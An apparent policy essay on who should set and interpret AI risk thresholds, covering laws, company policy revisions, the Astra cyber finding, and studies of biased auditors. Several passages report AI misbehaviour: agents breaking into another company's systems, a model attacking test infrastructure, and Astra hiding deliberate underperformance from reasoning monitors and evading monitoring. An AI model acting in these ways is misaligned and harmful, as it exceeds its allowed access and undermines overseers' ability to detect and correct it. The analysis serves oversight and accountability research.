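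Koessler and her co-authors consider risk thresholds more principled but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. They therefore recommend that, for now, a company define the risk it would accept, use that to help set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define the acceptable risk.

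A public limit on risk could be turned into a technical threshold. Suppose a government decides that no model may raise the yearly chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000. Intelligence analysts estimate that 50 groups attempt such an attack each year, and biologists estimate that each has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of success without AI. Dividing the permitted increase among the 50 groups gives 2 in 1,000,000 each, so a group's chance may rise from 1 to 3 in 1,000,000. A model therefore reaches the capability threshold if it more than triples a group's chance of success, and testers can design studies to find out whether it does.

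If there are really 200 groups, the permitted increase falls to 0.5 in 1,000,000 for each group, and the model may raise a group's chance by at most half. An error in counting the attackers can therefore change the threshold greatly, which is why Koessler and her co-authors would not yet base releases directly on risk estimates. The experts in this example supply only facts and estimates. Neither they nor a company that profits from the release has any special claim to choose the figure of 1 in 10,000.

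Companies may well be right that they understand the benefits of their models better than any official, and they can argue that they already take public safety into account. But most of the people who would die in a biological attack are not their customers and never agreed to accept that risk in return for the benefits. Anthropic concedes much of the case for outside evaluators when it says that third parties should ultimately decide which safety arguments are adequate. Whoever decides that also decides how much doubt is tolerable, and so sets part of the threshold. Anthropic also wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom.

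### What current law leaves to the companies

California's SB 53 leaves it to the company to measure, interpret the results and set the thresholds. A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it defines and assesses its thresholds and how it uses outside assessors. The state does not choose the thresholds or require an outside evaluation.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes much the same approach. The legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been a public, though vague, threshold. The amendments removed that ban.

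The California law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This is a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths or serious injuries in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic says that its policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and that separate documents cover legal definitions. Legislators and companies evidently disagree about what counts as a catastrophe, which is some evidence that it matters who decides.

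However, a definition of catastrophe sets only how bad an outcome has to be to count. California's definition covers any "foreseeable and material risk" of such an outcome, and the company decides how large a risk is acceptable. Two companies could both comply even if one accepted a chance of catastrophe a hundred times higher than the other did.

The EU's Code goes further on measurement and about as far on thresholds. Companies that sign it divide each serious risk into measurable tiers, normally defined by what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing a safety margin, and must not go ahead if it isn't. No public body sets the tiers in advance, but the European Commission's AI Office can question the companies' choices. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint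 independent experts to do so.

### The standards in the federal bills

The FRONTIER Act sets a public standard for acceptable risk. A developer's safeguards are sufficient if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. Developers would still write their own capability thresholds, subject to minimum framework requirements issued by a new Under Secretary of Commerce.

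This standard could permit a great deal of risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits and could cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. If the chance of catastrophe is 4%, the expected harm is $40 billion and the model passes. If the expected benefits double to $100 billion, the model passes at any chance below 10%. A fixed limit on the chance of catastrophe would not rise with the model's benefits.

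It also gives the verifier a job that goes beyond interpretation. Weighing benefits against deaths is a public judgement, and the Act would initially give it to a private organisation the developer selected. The verifier would probably also depend on the developer for its estimate of the benefits. It would be better for Congress or the Under Secretary to decide how to weigh the two, and for the verifier to report only on the risk.

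If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90, renewable only on a new finding.

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which, as Hashim describes it, would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The final interpreter would therefore be a judge with no stake in the release but also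 no training in the evidence.

| Rules | Measuring | Interpreting | Setting thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Company | Company | Company; the state defines catastrophe |
| New York's RAISE Act | Company | Company | Company |
| EU Code | Company and usually outside evaluators | Company; the AI Office can question it | Company |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Company | Company and licensed verifier; Secretary of Commerce in an emergency | Company for capabilities; Congress for acceptable risk |
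| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | Company and outside evaluators | Evaluators; a federal court if the government wants a model blocked | Congress defines when a court may block |

Both federal texts would also override state laws such as those in California, New York and Illinois. In June, Anthropic argued that Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the toughest measures in Anthropic's own framework. Anthropic's October draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. After safety advocates protested, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

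### Expertise and politics

Officials who set thresholds may know much less than the companies they regulate. This is a strong argument against having them write test scores into law, but a weaker one against having them choose the acceptable level of risk, because they need only technical advice to do that. Governments can also acquire expertise. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested Astra on its own simulated networks, and Anthropic wrote in its June framework that government evaluators could eventually replace private ones.

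*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends the FRONTIER Act's reliance on private verifiers. It argues that the government could not simply pay its own testing centre to run adequate tests, because such tests do not exist yet. A private verifier would lack these tests too, but several verifiers might try different solutions. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a similar division of work in 2023, in which the government would set the objectives and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them.

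A threshold fixed by law can also go out of date, as Anthropic's early threshold for autonomous replication did within a year. The FRONTIER Act, for example, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Under Secretary may raise that figure but not lower it. As training becomes more efficient, developers may be able to build dangerous models with less computing power, and the Under Secretary could not bring them under the Act. Anthropic's draft is even more rigid, since the Commerce Department could never define what counts as a safe model. A sensible arrangement would let an agency raise or lower the technical thresholds, with published reasons, while the legislature decided how much risk is acceptable.

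Politics is the more worrying problem. A government could use its power over releases to punish a company it disliked or to favour one it needed. Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote its draft partly to protect itself from an executive branch that had already targeted it. A government could just as easily set a threshold that is too lenient because it wants its country to lead in AI.

The FRONTIER Act would limit abuse by requiring written findings, a quick hearing for the developer at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then court review. Anthropic's June framework offers the further options of letting an agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant risk, and never on its own opinion of a model, and of requiring it to treat equally capable models alike. These limits make it harder for an agency to invent a danger,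 but they don't address its failure to act when a danger is real.

Anthropic's draft guards mainly against excessive intervention. The court would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode notes that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge who followed the text closely might therefore weigh only the harm of blocking it.

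Setting the threshold early may offer better protection than any of these procedures. If a legislature chooses an acceptable level of risk before anyone knows which company's model will reach it first, it has much less opportunity to help a friend or punish an enemy than an official who chooses the level while judging a particular model.

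## How companies have read their own results

AI companies have had to apply thresholds they wrote themselves, usually with a particular model waiting for release, whereas a legislature could set an acceptable level of risk before knowing whose model would reach it first. Nothing the companies have published proves that motivated interpretation determined how they read a result. However, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research became harder to cross while its models were getting closer to it. OpenAI's finding that Astra had reached the Critical level is evidence against motivated interpretation, because a company looking for a reason to release its model quickly would have been unlikely to reach that conclusion.

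Honest and biased assessors can reach the same conclusion and explain it in the same words. To tell them apart, an outsider would need records from before the decision, which companies seldom publish. These include dated drafts of a threshold, the scores the company had when it changed the threshold, and any written dissents.

### The replication threshold

Until October 2024, a model that reached Anthropic's threshold for autonomous replication would have required the company's ASL-3 standard, a package of security measures and protections against misuse. Anthropic then turned the threshold into a checkpoint, so a model that reached it would lead the company to prepare stronger safeguards faster but not oblige it to apply them. The test for this level used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours.

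This decision concerned the threshold, not any model's score. It placed no burden on Anthropic and removed one of the ways a model could trigger ASL-3. The company first activated ASL-3 seven months later, because of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

The innocent explanation is fairly convincing, because Anthropic had described the original threshold as provisional and, in the same revision, added a new one for models that can significantly advance AI development. A company that only wanted to escape its own rules would have had no reason to add a threshold.

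The tests themselves are a better reason for doubt. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that some evaluations had not used basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy, finished one round of tests three days late, and failed to design one set of tests around the required safety buffer. Anthropic judged that these problems posed minimal risk.

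Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, so this error favoured release. But a company that searches for breaches of its own policy will find only errors of this kind, because testing harder than required is not a breach. The list is therefore weak evidence of bias, and Anthropic published it voluntarily. The most useful record would be the newest model's score on the two-to-eight-hour tasks on the day someone first proposed the checkpoint. Anthropic gained little by the change if that score was far below the threshold, but the timing would look much worse if it was close.

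### Claude Opus 4.6 and the staff survey

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for automated research into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could dramatically speed up "effective scaling", which combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

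The subjective part was the survey of 16 employees that METR later criticised. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic used the answers to argue for the much broader conclusion that if Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job at Anthropic, the risk from its automating any kind of research was very low.

Asking the people who use a model every day is reasonable when the tests have become too easy, but the way Anthropic did it is harder to defend. It followed up with only the five people whose first answers pointed towards danger. People also often misjudge what a model can do for them, and METR warned that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to this kind of survey. The respondents also worked for Anthropic, whose model they were judging.

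METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including early results on a coding benchmark called MirrorCode. The method was biased, though it may have given the right answer in this case. Its main problem is that it would probably have given the same answer for a somewhat more capable model.

Crossing the lower level would have required Anthropic to write an affirmative case, a document identifying the most immediate risks from a model with bad goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the determination, so it had already done much of the work that a positive finding would have required. This weakens the case for motivated interpretation, though perhaps not by much. Karnofsky thought that declaring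 a research threshold crossed would in practice have forced the company to slow down or pause, and staff who shared that view would have expected much more serious consequences than having to write one more document.

Anthropic could show which explanation is right by releasing the original survey answers, its messages to the five respondents, and any follow-up plan it wrote before the answers came in. If it planned to question everyone but abandoned the plan after the first results, that would count against the company. If it never had a plan, carelessness is the more likely explanation.

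The conclusions also depend heavily on the burden of proof. In May 2025 Anthropic could not make a good enough argument that the risk from biological weapons was low, so it applied the stronger protections. In February 2026 it found it hard to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for automated research, but reported that it had not. The evidence may have been stronger in the second case. A written standard for ruling out a threshold, the same for every danger, would have let outsiders check.

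### Three wordings in five months

Fourteen days after the Opus 4.6 determination, Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the lower research level. The new policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), had a single threshold for automated research, which was much closer to the old higher level. The company reworded it in April and again in July.

| Date | What counts as crossing |
|---|---|
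| March 2025, lower level | A model can fully automate entry-level AI research |
| February 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year |
| April 2026 | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost; **or** progress is double what Anthropic would expect without AI's help, plausibly because of automation, and the trend "could lead" to further acceleration |
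| July 2026 | The same replacement test; **or** progress is double both what Anthropic would expect without AI's help and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without it, plausibly because of automation, and the trend "seems likely to lead" to further acceleration |

The February change made the threshold much harder to cross. A company could hand all its entry-level research to a model and still be far from doubling the pace of progress, since senior researchers would continue to choose the experiments and computing power would remain limited. Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that one company can't make the industry safe by stopping alone. That reason supports changing what happens when a model crosses a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the threshold itself had to rise. In the new policy, Anthropic acknowledged that it might be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured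 thresholds with lighter requirements, though it had just removed one that fit this description.

The April change is harder to classify. Readers had pointed out that the February wording could mean doubling researchers' productivity, which is easier than doubling progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) excluded that reading. It also added the replacement test, a second way for models to cross the threshold. Finally, it changed the baseline from a fixed historical period to an estimate of how fast progress would be today without AI. The new baseline could make the threshold easier or harder to cross, depending on that estimate.

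If, hypothetically, AI progress ran at 10 units a year from 2018 to 2024, and this was the fastest sustained rate seen without significant help from AI, the February wording would require 20 units a year. The April wording requires twice the rate expected today without AI. The July wording requires the April threshold or twice the historical record, whichever is higher.

| | Rate today without AI | Actual rate | February: needs 20 | April | July |
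|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other sources of progress have slowed | 6 | 13 | Not crossed | Crossed (needs 12) | Not crossed (needs 20) |
| Other sources of progress have sped up | 12 | 22 | Crossed | Not crossed (needs 24) | Not crossed (needs 24) |

On speed alone, the July wording is always at least as hard to meet as either earlier version. Changing "could" to "seems likely to" made it even harder to meet.

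Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains the July change with a case like the first row of the table, in which progress is constant or slowing but would be far slower without AI tools. Anthropic says it would not consider the threshold crossed in this case, because the trend might continue if other factors kept cancelling out AI's contribution. It wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and it admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

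The explanation is coherent, but in the first row AI accounts for more than half of all progress (7 of the 13 units), and many outsiders would want a warning by then. The threshold also determines whether Anthropic may have to submit a heavily redacted report to outside reviewers, so wording that makes the threshold harder to meet postpones that duty too.

In May, Anthropic revised another threshold, the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. The April policy had required that the weapons have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 and that the model be able to significantly help expert-backed teams. The May version counts weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But the model must now be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists, which makes the threshold harder to reach.

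Of these changes, three clearly loosened a requirement: the replication checkpoint, the loss of the entry-level research threshold, and the July wording. Two clearly tightened the policy by adding a research threshold in October 2024 and a threshold for weapons development by state programmes in March 2025. If each change had been equally likely to loosen or tighten the policy, at least three of the five would have loosened it half the time, so the count is not evidence of a tendency in either direction.

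The order of the changes is more suggestive. Anthropic added thresholds early and raised the one for research when its models were approaching it. Motivated interpretation would produce this order, but so would ordinary learning, because people often notice that a definition is badly written only when they have to apply it. It would help to know how much Anthropic estimated AI was speeding up its progress when someone first proposed the July wording. An estimate close to double would suggest that the company raised the threshold to keep a model from crossing it, while an estimate of 1.3 times would make this unlikely.

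### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic applied the July wording five weeks later in its second Risk Report. The report came out on 14 August and also covered an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Anthropic found that none of its models had crossed its threshold for automated research, and rated the risk from such research as low. Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products, and research was significantly faster as a result. But Anthropic did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of the work, according to a news report carried by Webull. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements in the models.

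On that estimate, the July rewording did not change the outcome. Doubling the speed of research is generally easier than doubling progress, as Anthropic acknowledges in its definition, so if research was going less than twice as fast, the models would probably have stayed below the April threshold too. The outcome under the February wording is less clear, because growth in computing power and staff may have raised the pace of progress well above that of 2018–2024.

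The estimate is fragile, though. A month later, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The company based this figure on ratings by its own models.

A moderate error in the rated share of work that Claude leads could move the estimated research speed-up from just above two times to below it. If Claude leads 26% of the work and that part takes almost no time, while people do the other 74% one and a half times as fast as before, the whole takes 0.74 ÷ 1.5, or about 49%, of the original time. Research then goes slightly more than twice as fast. If Claude leads only 15%, the speed-up is about 1.8 times. This rough calculation overstates the speed-up, since the work Claude leads does take time and needs supervision.

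Anthropic may have used models as raters simply because there was too much work for people to read. The models might overstate or understate Claude's share of the work, and Anthropic could benefit commercially from either error, since a large share impresses customers and a small one keeps the company away from its threshold. To find out which way the ratings lean, Anthropic could have people outside the research teams rate a random sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings.

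The August report also contains findings unfavorable to the company. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It also retroactively raised one of its February ratings from very low to low after discovering that its biological-weapons filters had not been running on contractors' platforms. The Next Web quotes its explanation that the earlier report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

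That looks like an honest mistake, because nobody had thought about the platforms, and a company set on protecting its February rating could have described the fault without changing it. The correction was also fairly easy for Anthropic to make, since it has to do no more under a low rating than under a very low one, and it could present the revision as candour.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, complains more generally in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic concedes versions of his objections at several points but "doesn't alter its conclusions". One would expect such a gap between the analysis and the summary from assessors who know which answer is convenient, but it is also common in long documents by many authors. Successive drafts would show whether the conclusion was written before the concessions, and internal comments might show that someone had pointed out the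 mismatch.

Mowshowitz also finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of the main dangers it assesses. Its current policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, but none for hacking. Anthropic may believe that a cyberattack alone would rarely be catastrophic enough to qualify. But without a threshold, it never has to make the kind of finding that OpenAI made about Astra, however good its models become at breaking into computers, so the decision to omit one deserves as much scrutiny as any rewording.

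### What the Critical finding cost OpenAI

OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out the Critical level of cyber capability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the delay might be the first public example of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

It is hard to tell how much the finding slowed OpenAI down, because the company was already slowing down for another reason. In July, its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test. In response, it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the finding on Astra then led OpenAI to monitor every use of the model with tools, not only training and tests. On 18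 August, a significant number of research jobs and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run were still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August.

The finding also led OpenAI to restrict Astra's most advanced cyber functions and to warn users that its safety checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security. Customers could notice these limits and switch to a competitor.

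Some of OpenAI's interests favored a Critical rating. Such a rating signals to buyers that a model is extremely capable. After the July incident the company also had reason to look careful, and a low rating followed by another break-in would have been disastrous. But OpenAI could have had most of these benefits by saying only that it could not rule out that the model met the threshold. Declaring the threshold met set a precedent for every later model, and OpenAI had evidence it could have used to avoid that declaration.

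That evidence came from Irregular, which had seen no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular also tested Astra on seven challenges from its most difficult class, and Astra solved none. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use of the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but both of OpenAI's definitions of Critical refer to hardened systems. OpenAI could have cited these findings to support a lower rating.

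Motivated interpretation is therefore a poor explanation of this finding. The recommendation sent to OpenAI's leadership, with its date and any dissents, would show whether the assessors all agreed or whether someone had argued unsuccessfully for the lower rating.

### Outside confirmation in December

Three months after the release, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a result that supports the rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) describes attacks by Astra and its successor on a simulated company network, which the institute had hardened without planting any way in. Both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed, and did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

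This fits OpenAI's second definition of Critical better than its first. The second describes a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish, while the first requires working attacks on "many" real systems. There are also reasons for caution, since nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company's security staff might have noticed the intruder, but a skilled attacker could try many companies at that price.

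The institute does not sell Astra, and it designed the network itself, so its agreement is much better evidence than another test by OpenAI would have been. The case also shows that an outside body can check a company's interpretation after the fact, even when it had no part in the determination. Such a check is least useful when the company has wrongly cleared a model, because the public would already have had the model for three months.

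### The halt in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's conduct after the finding is more open to criticism. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards for that level. In August the company paused only some activities and continued others, including smaller-scale training.

In its defence, OpenAI can say that the halt applied only once a model had reached the Critical level, and that on 7 August it did not yet know whether Astra had. It can also say that it specified the safeguards that day, when it announced isolated testing environments, encryption of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), restricted network access and universal monitoring.

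The first defence would leave the halt with almost no effect. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and announced on 1 September that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. If the duty to halt began with the formal finding, the company had met the condition for lifting the halt before the duty began. A company that can choose the date of a determination can always avoid a halt by waiting until it has met that condition.

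The second defence is better, but it lists measures without setting a standard for how well they have to work. OpenAI wrote the requirements, built the safeguards, tested them with some outside help, and decided they were good enough. Pressure to release the model could therefore have influenced the judgement on safeguards even if it didn't affect the finding about capability.

The evidence on the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. According to OpenAI, four private firms failed to find a sufficiently serious way around the protections. In tests based on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure 56% of the time, and Astra never did.

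But OpenAI also relied on monitors that read Astra's written reasoning, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what that reasoning revealed. When OpenAI told Astra to perform badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, the monitors usually missed it. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this without being told to. Before the release, the UK institute had found that Astra had capabilities that could let it evade monitoring, and had been unable to finish testing it as an agent.

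OpenAI disclosed these weaknesses when it released Astra on 3 September. It argued that they appeared mostly when testers told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra otherwise behaved better than its predecessor. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to explain that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable, which was already true at release.

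OpenAI may have made a reasonable judgement in a hurry, since no rule could have specified adequate safeguards before anyone knew what a Critical model was like. Or it may have adjusted the standard to fit what it could build in four weeks. A dated draft of the standard would be the best evidence of which happened. If OpenAI fixed the required refusal rate and monitoring performance before it tested Astra, and the model then met them, the case for an honest judgement would be strong. If the figures first appeared alongside the results, nobody could tell whether they had been requirements.

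### Findings that went OpenAI's way

The same system card contains two findings that were more convenient for the company, and both are informative about how to judge such cases.

OpenAI replaced two of its tests for the Critical level in biology while it was assessing Astra, but it also published Astra's results on the old tests. Astra scored 0% on picking out the protein that would bind to a target, compared with an indicative threshold of 30%, and about 11% on designing DNA sequences, compared with a threshold of 90%. Its predecessor had done better on both. Astra was far below the old thresholds as well as the new ones, so the replacement did not affect the finding. Changing tests during an assessment still looks suspicious, because a company can always drop a test that its model is about to fail. OpenAI says it started work on the new tests before it began testing Astra, and a dated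 plan could confirm this. Publishing results on both versions is an even better safeguard, because outsiders can see for themselves whether the change mattered.

The other finding concerned AI self-improvement. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold in this category if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One of the company's tests uses 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, and experienced staff had taken hours or days to fix them. Astra solved 78% of them. OpenAI reported that this was below its indicative threshold and determined that the model had not reached the High level.

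Many people would expect an assistant that can fix three-quarters of such bugs to be worth at least one good engineer. OpenAI points out that the model still solves only some of the difficult debugging tasks, and does not regard research debugging as fully solved. The company also had little to gain from the lower rating in the short term, because a High rating for self-improvement requires strong security controls that Astra already needed for its biology and cyber ratings. In the longer term, a High rating would have brought the company closer to another Critical level that requires a halt. Knowing when OpenAI chose the indicative threshold would help show whether Astra's result influenced it. OpenAI had used the same set of tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may well have set the threshold before it saw Astra's score.

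### A Google model that reached an alert threshold

Google has also reported an unwelcome result. Its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models says that Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the corresponding Critical Capability Level, at which a model could significantly help with high-impact attacks. Google thought a later version might reach that level within months. It responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards, and kept the model available.

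This is how an alert threshold should work, and by reporting the alert Google gave outsiders a warning they could not have got elsewhere. The alert also required less of Google than the critical level would have. An alert calls for a response plan, whereas at the critical level Google would have had to show that the remaining risk was acceptable before releasing the model. A company can therefore report an alert readily and still be biased when judging whether the model has reached the critical level. Google did not name the people who made that judgment.

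Version 3.1 lets Google raise its alert thresholds, which makes the case harder to follow up because the company could now do so to avoid repeating an awkward announcement. A public log of each alert threshold, its date, every change to it and the latest model's score at the time would let outsiders judge whether a change was a sensible correction. To publish it, Google would have to reveal very little about how to carry out an attack.

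## Experiments on assessors with a stake in the answer

A company's record seldom shows whether a stake changed how the company interpreted a result, because nobody knows what the same people would have concluded without that stake. Experiments avoid this problem by assigning stakes at random. If people with different stakes then judge the same evidence differently, the stakes are the likely cause.

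### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The most realistic of these experiments took place in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required many of its most polluting plants to hire a private auditor each year, who measured their emissions on three visits and reported to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could lose it for a false report, and could not audit the same plant for more than three years running. But the plant chose the auditor and paid about 24,000 rupees on average. Proper measurements at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

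Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years on a trial of 473 plants. At a random half of them, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
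- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors closest to the repeat measurements earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Late in the trial, the engineers repeated measurements at a sample of these plants too. For boiler particulates, the plants' auditors had reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Of the auditors' readings, 73% were just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. If the plants had been aiming just under the limit to save money, the engineers would have found the same cluster.

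Across all pollutants, auditors hired by the plants falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new arrangement lowered this by 23 percentage points, or roughly 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants that had not hired them, so the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

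### How much of this was independence?

The trial cannot answer this, because the researchers introduced the changes together. Auditors under the new rules no longer depended on the plant for work, but they also earned more and knew that someone might check their readings.

Duflo and colleagues think the parts of the treatment depend on one another, because an auditor who is checked but still has to win clients can profit from a reputation for leniency, and an assigned auditor whom nobody checks can take a bribe. There is some evidence that pay for accuracy had its own effect, because reported pollution at the treated plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when that pay began. But it began for all the treated plants at the same time, so another change could explain the rise.

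Anthropic proposes random assignment and a common fund for AI evaluators, which are two of the four changes in the trial. The trial provides no evidence that they would work without the other two, repeat tests and a reward for accuracy.

Much of what the trial corrected was also fraud. Auditors who invent readings know they are doing so, and will report the real ones if given a good enough reason. Motivated interpretation is harder to correct with money, because the assessors believe what they report.

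### Auditors who believed their own figures

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for this kind of bias in 139 working auditors from a large accounting firm, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases that accounting rules did not clearly settle, and judged whether the company's treatment was acceptable. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The difference is modest, but the auditors had little at stake because no real client existed, and the consent form had told them that the study was about auditor independence and bias.

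A second experiment put 112 members of the public into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All four read the same file on a company that was for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave a valuation that only the experimenters would see. They earned a bonus if it came close to the valuation a panel of professors had settled on, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Since the bias cost them money, the agents presumably believed their figures. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $0.1 million, but those valuations averaged $4.2 million less than the panel's.

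Agents on a flat fee were not significantly less biased than agents whose pay depended on the sale price or on winning more work from the client. If that held at an AI company, paying interpreters in cash instead of shares would do little to reduce their bias. But the experiment had only 56 agents, split among three kinds of pay, with only a few dollars at stake, so it is poor evidence about people whose shares may be worth millions.

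In a third experiment, also with 112 people, every agent received a flat fee. The sellers' agents still valued the company at about $16.5 million and the buyers' agents at $11.3 million. Getting to know the client beforehand made no significant difference. When the agents could bet on being within $1.5 million of the panel's valuation, 57% took the bet, but only 25% were that close.

### Two sides, one case file

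Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues ran a series of experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One participant played the plaintiff and another the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence and predicted how much a judge had awarded after reading those pages, with a reward for accurate predictions. They then tried to settle. In the early experiments, the plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice the defendants'.

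One version tested when the bias arises. Some participants learned which side they were on before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their predictions (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). The idea was that people find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997), a review of this research, concluded that the bias comes from selective evaluation of the information. An interpreter should therefore record a judgement before learning which answer the company would like, though at an AI company everyone usually knows that already.

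Having to argue for one side may be enough to bias someone's judgment. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, randomly assigned 391 law students to roles in a mock Supreme Court argument. Afterwards, 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against it and 40% of those who had played a judge. In most of the classes, the students had learned their roles no more than about 40 minutes earlier. Because the argument was already over and the students gained nothing from a biased prediction, Spamann prefers the term "role-induced bias" to "motivated reasoning". The 30-point gap could arise even if 70% of the students were unbiased.

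Experts are susceptible too. *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settling lawsuits, reports that psychologists given the same facts about a defendant assign a higher risk score if they believe the prosecution hired them. At an AI company, an engineer told to argue that a model is below a threshold may come to believe it, even if they own no shares in the company. An outsider hired to find faults may be biased toward concluding that the model is above the threshold.

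### What helps and what does not

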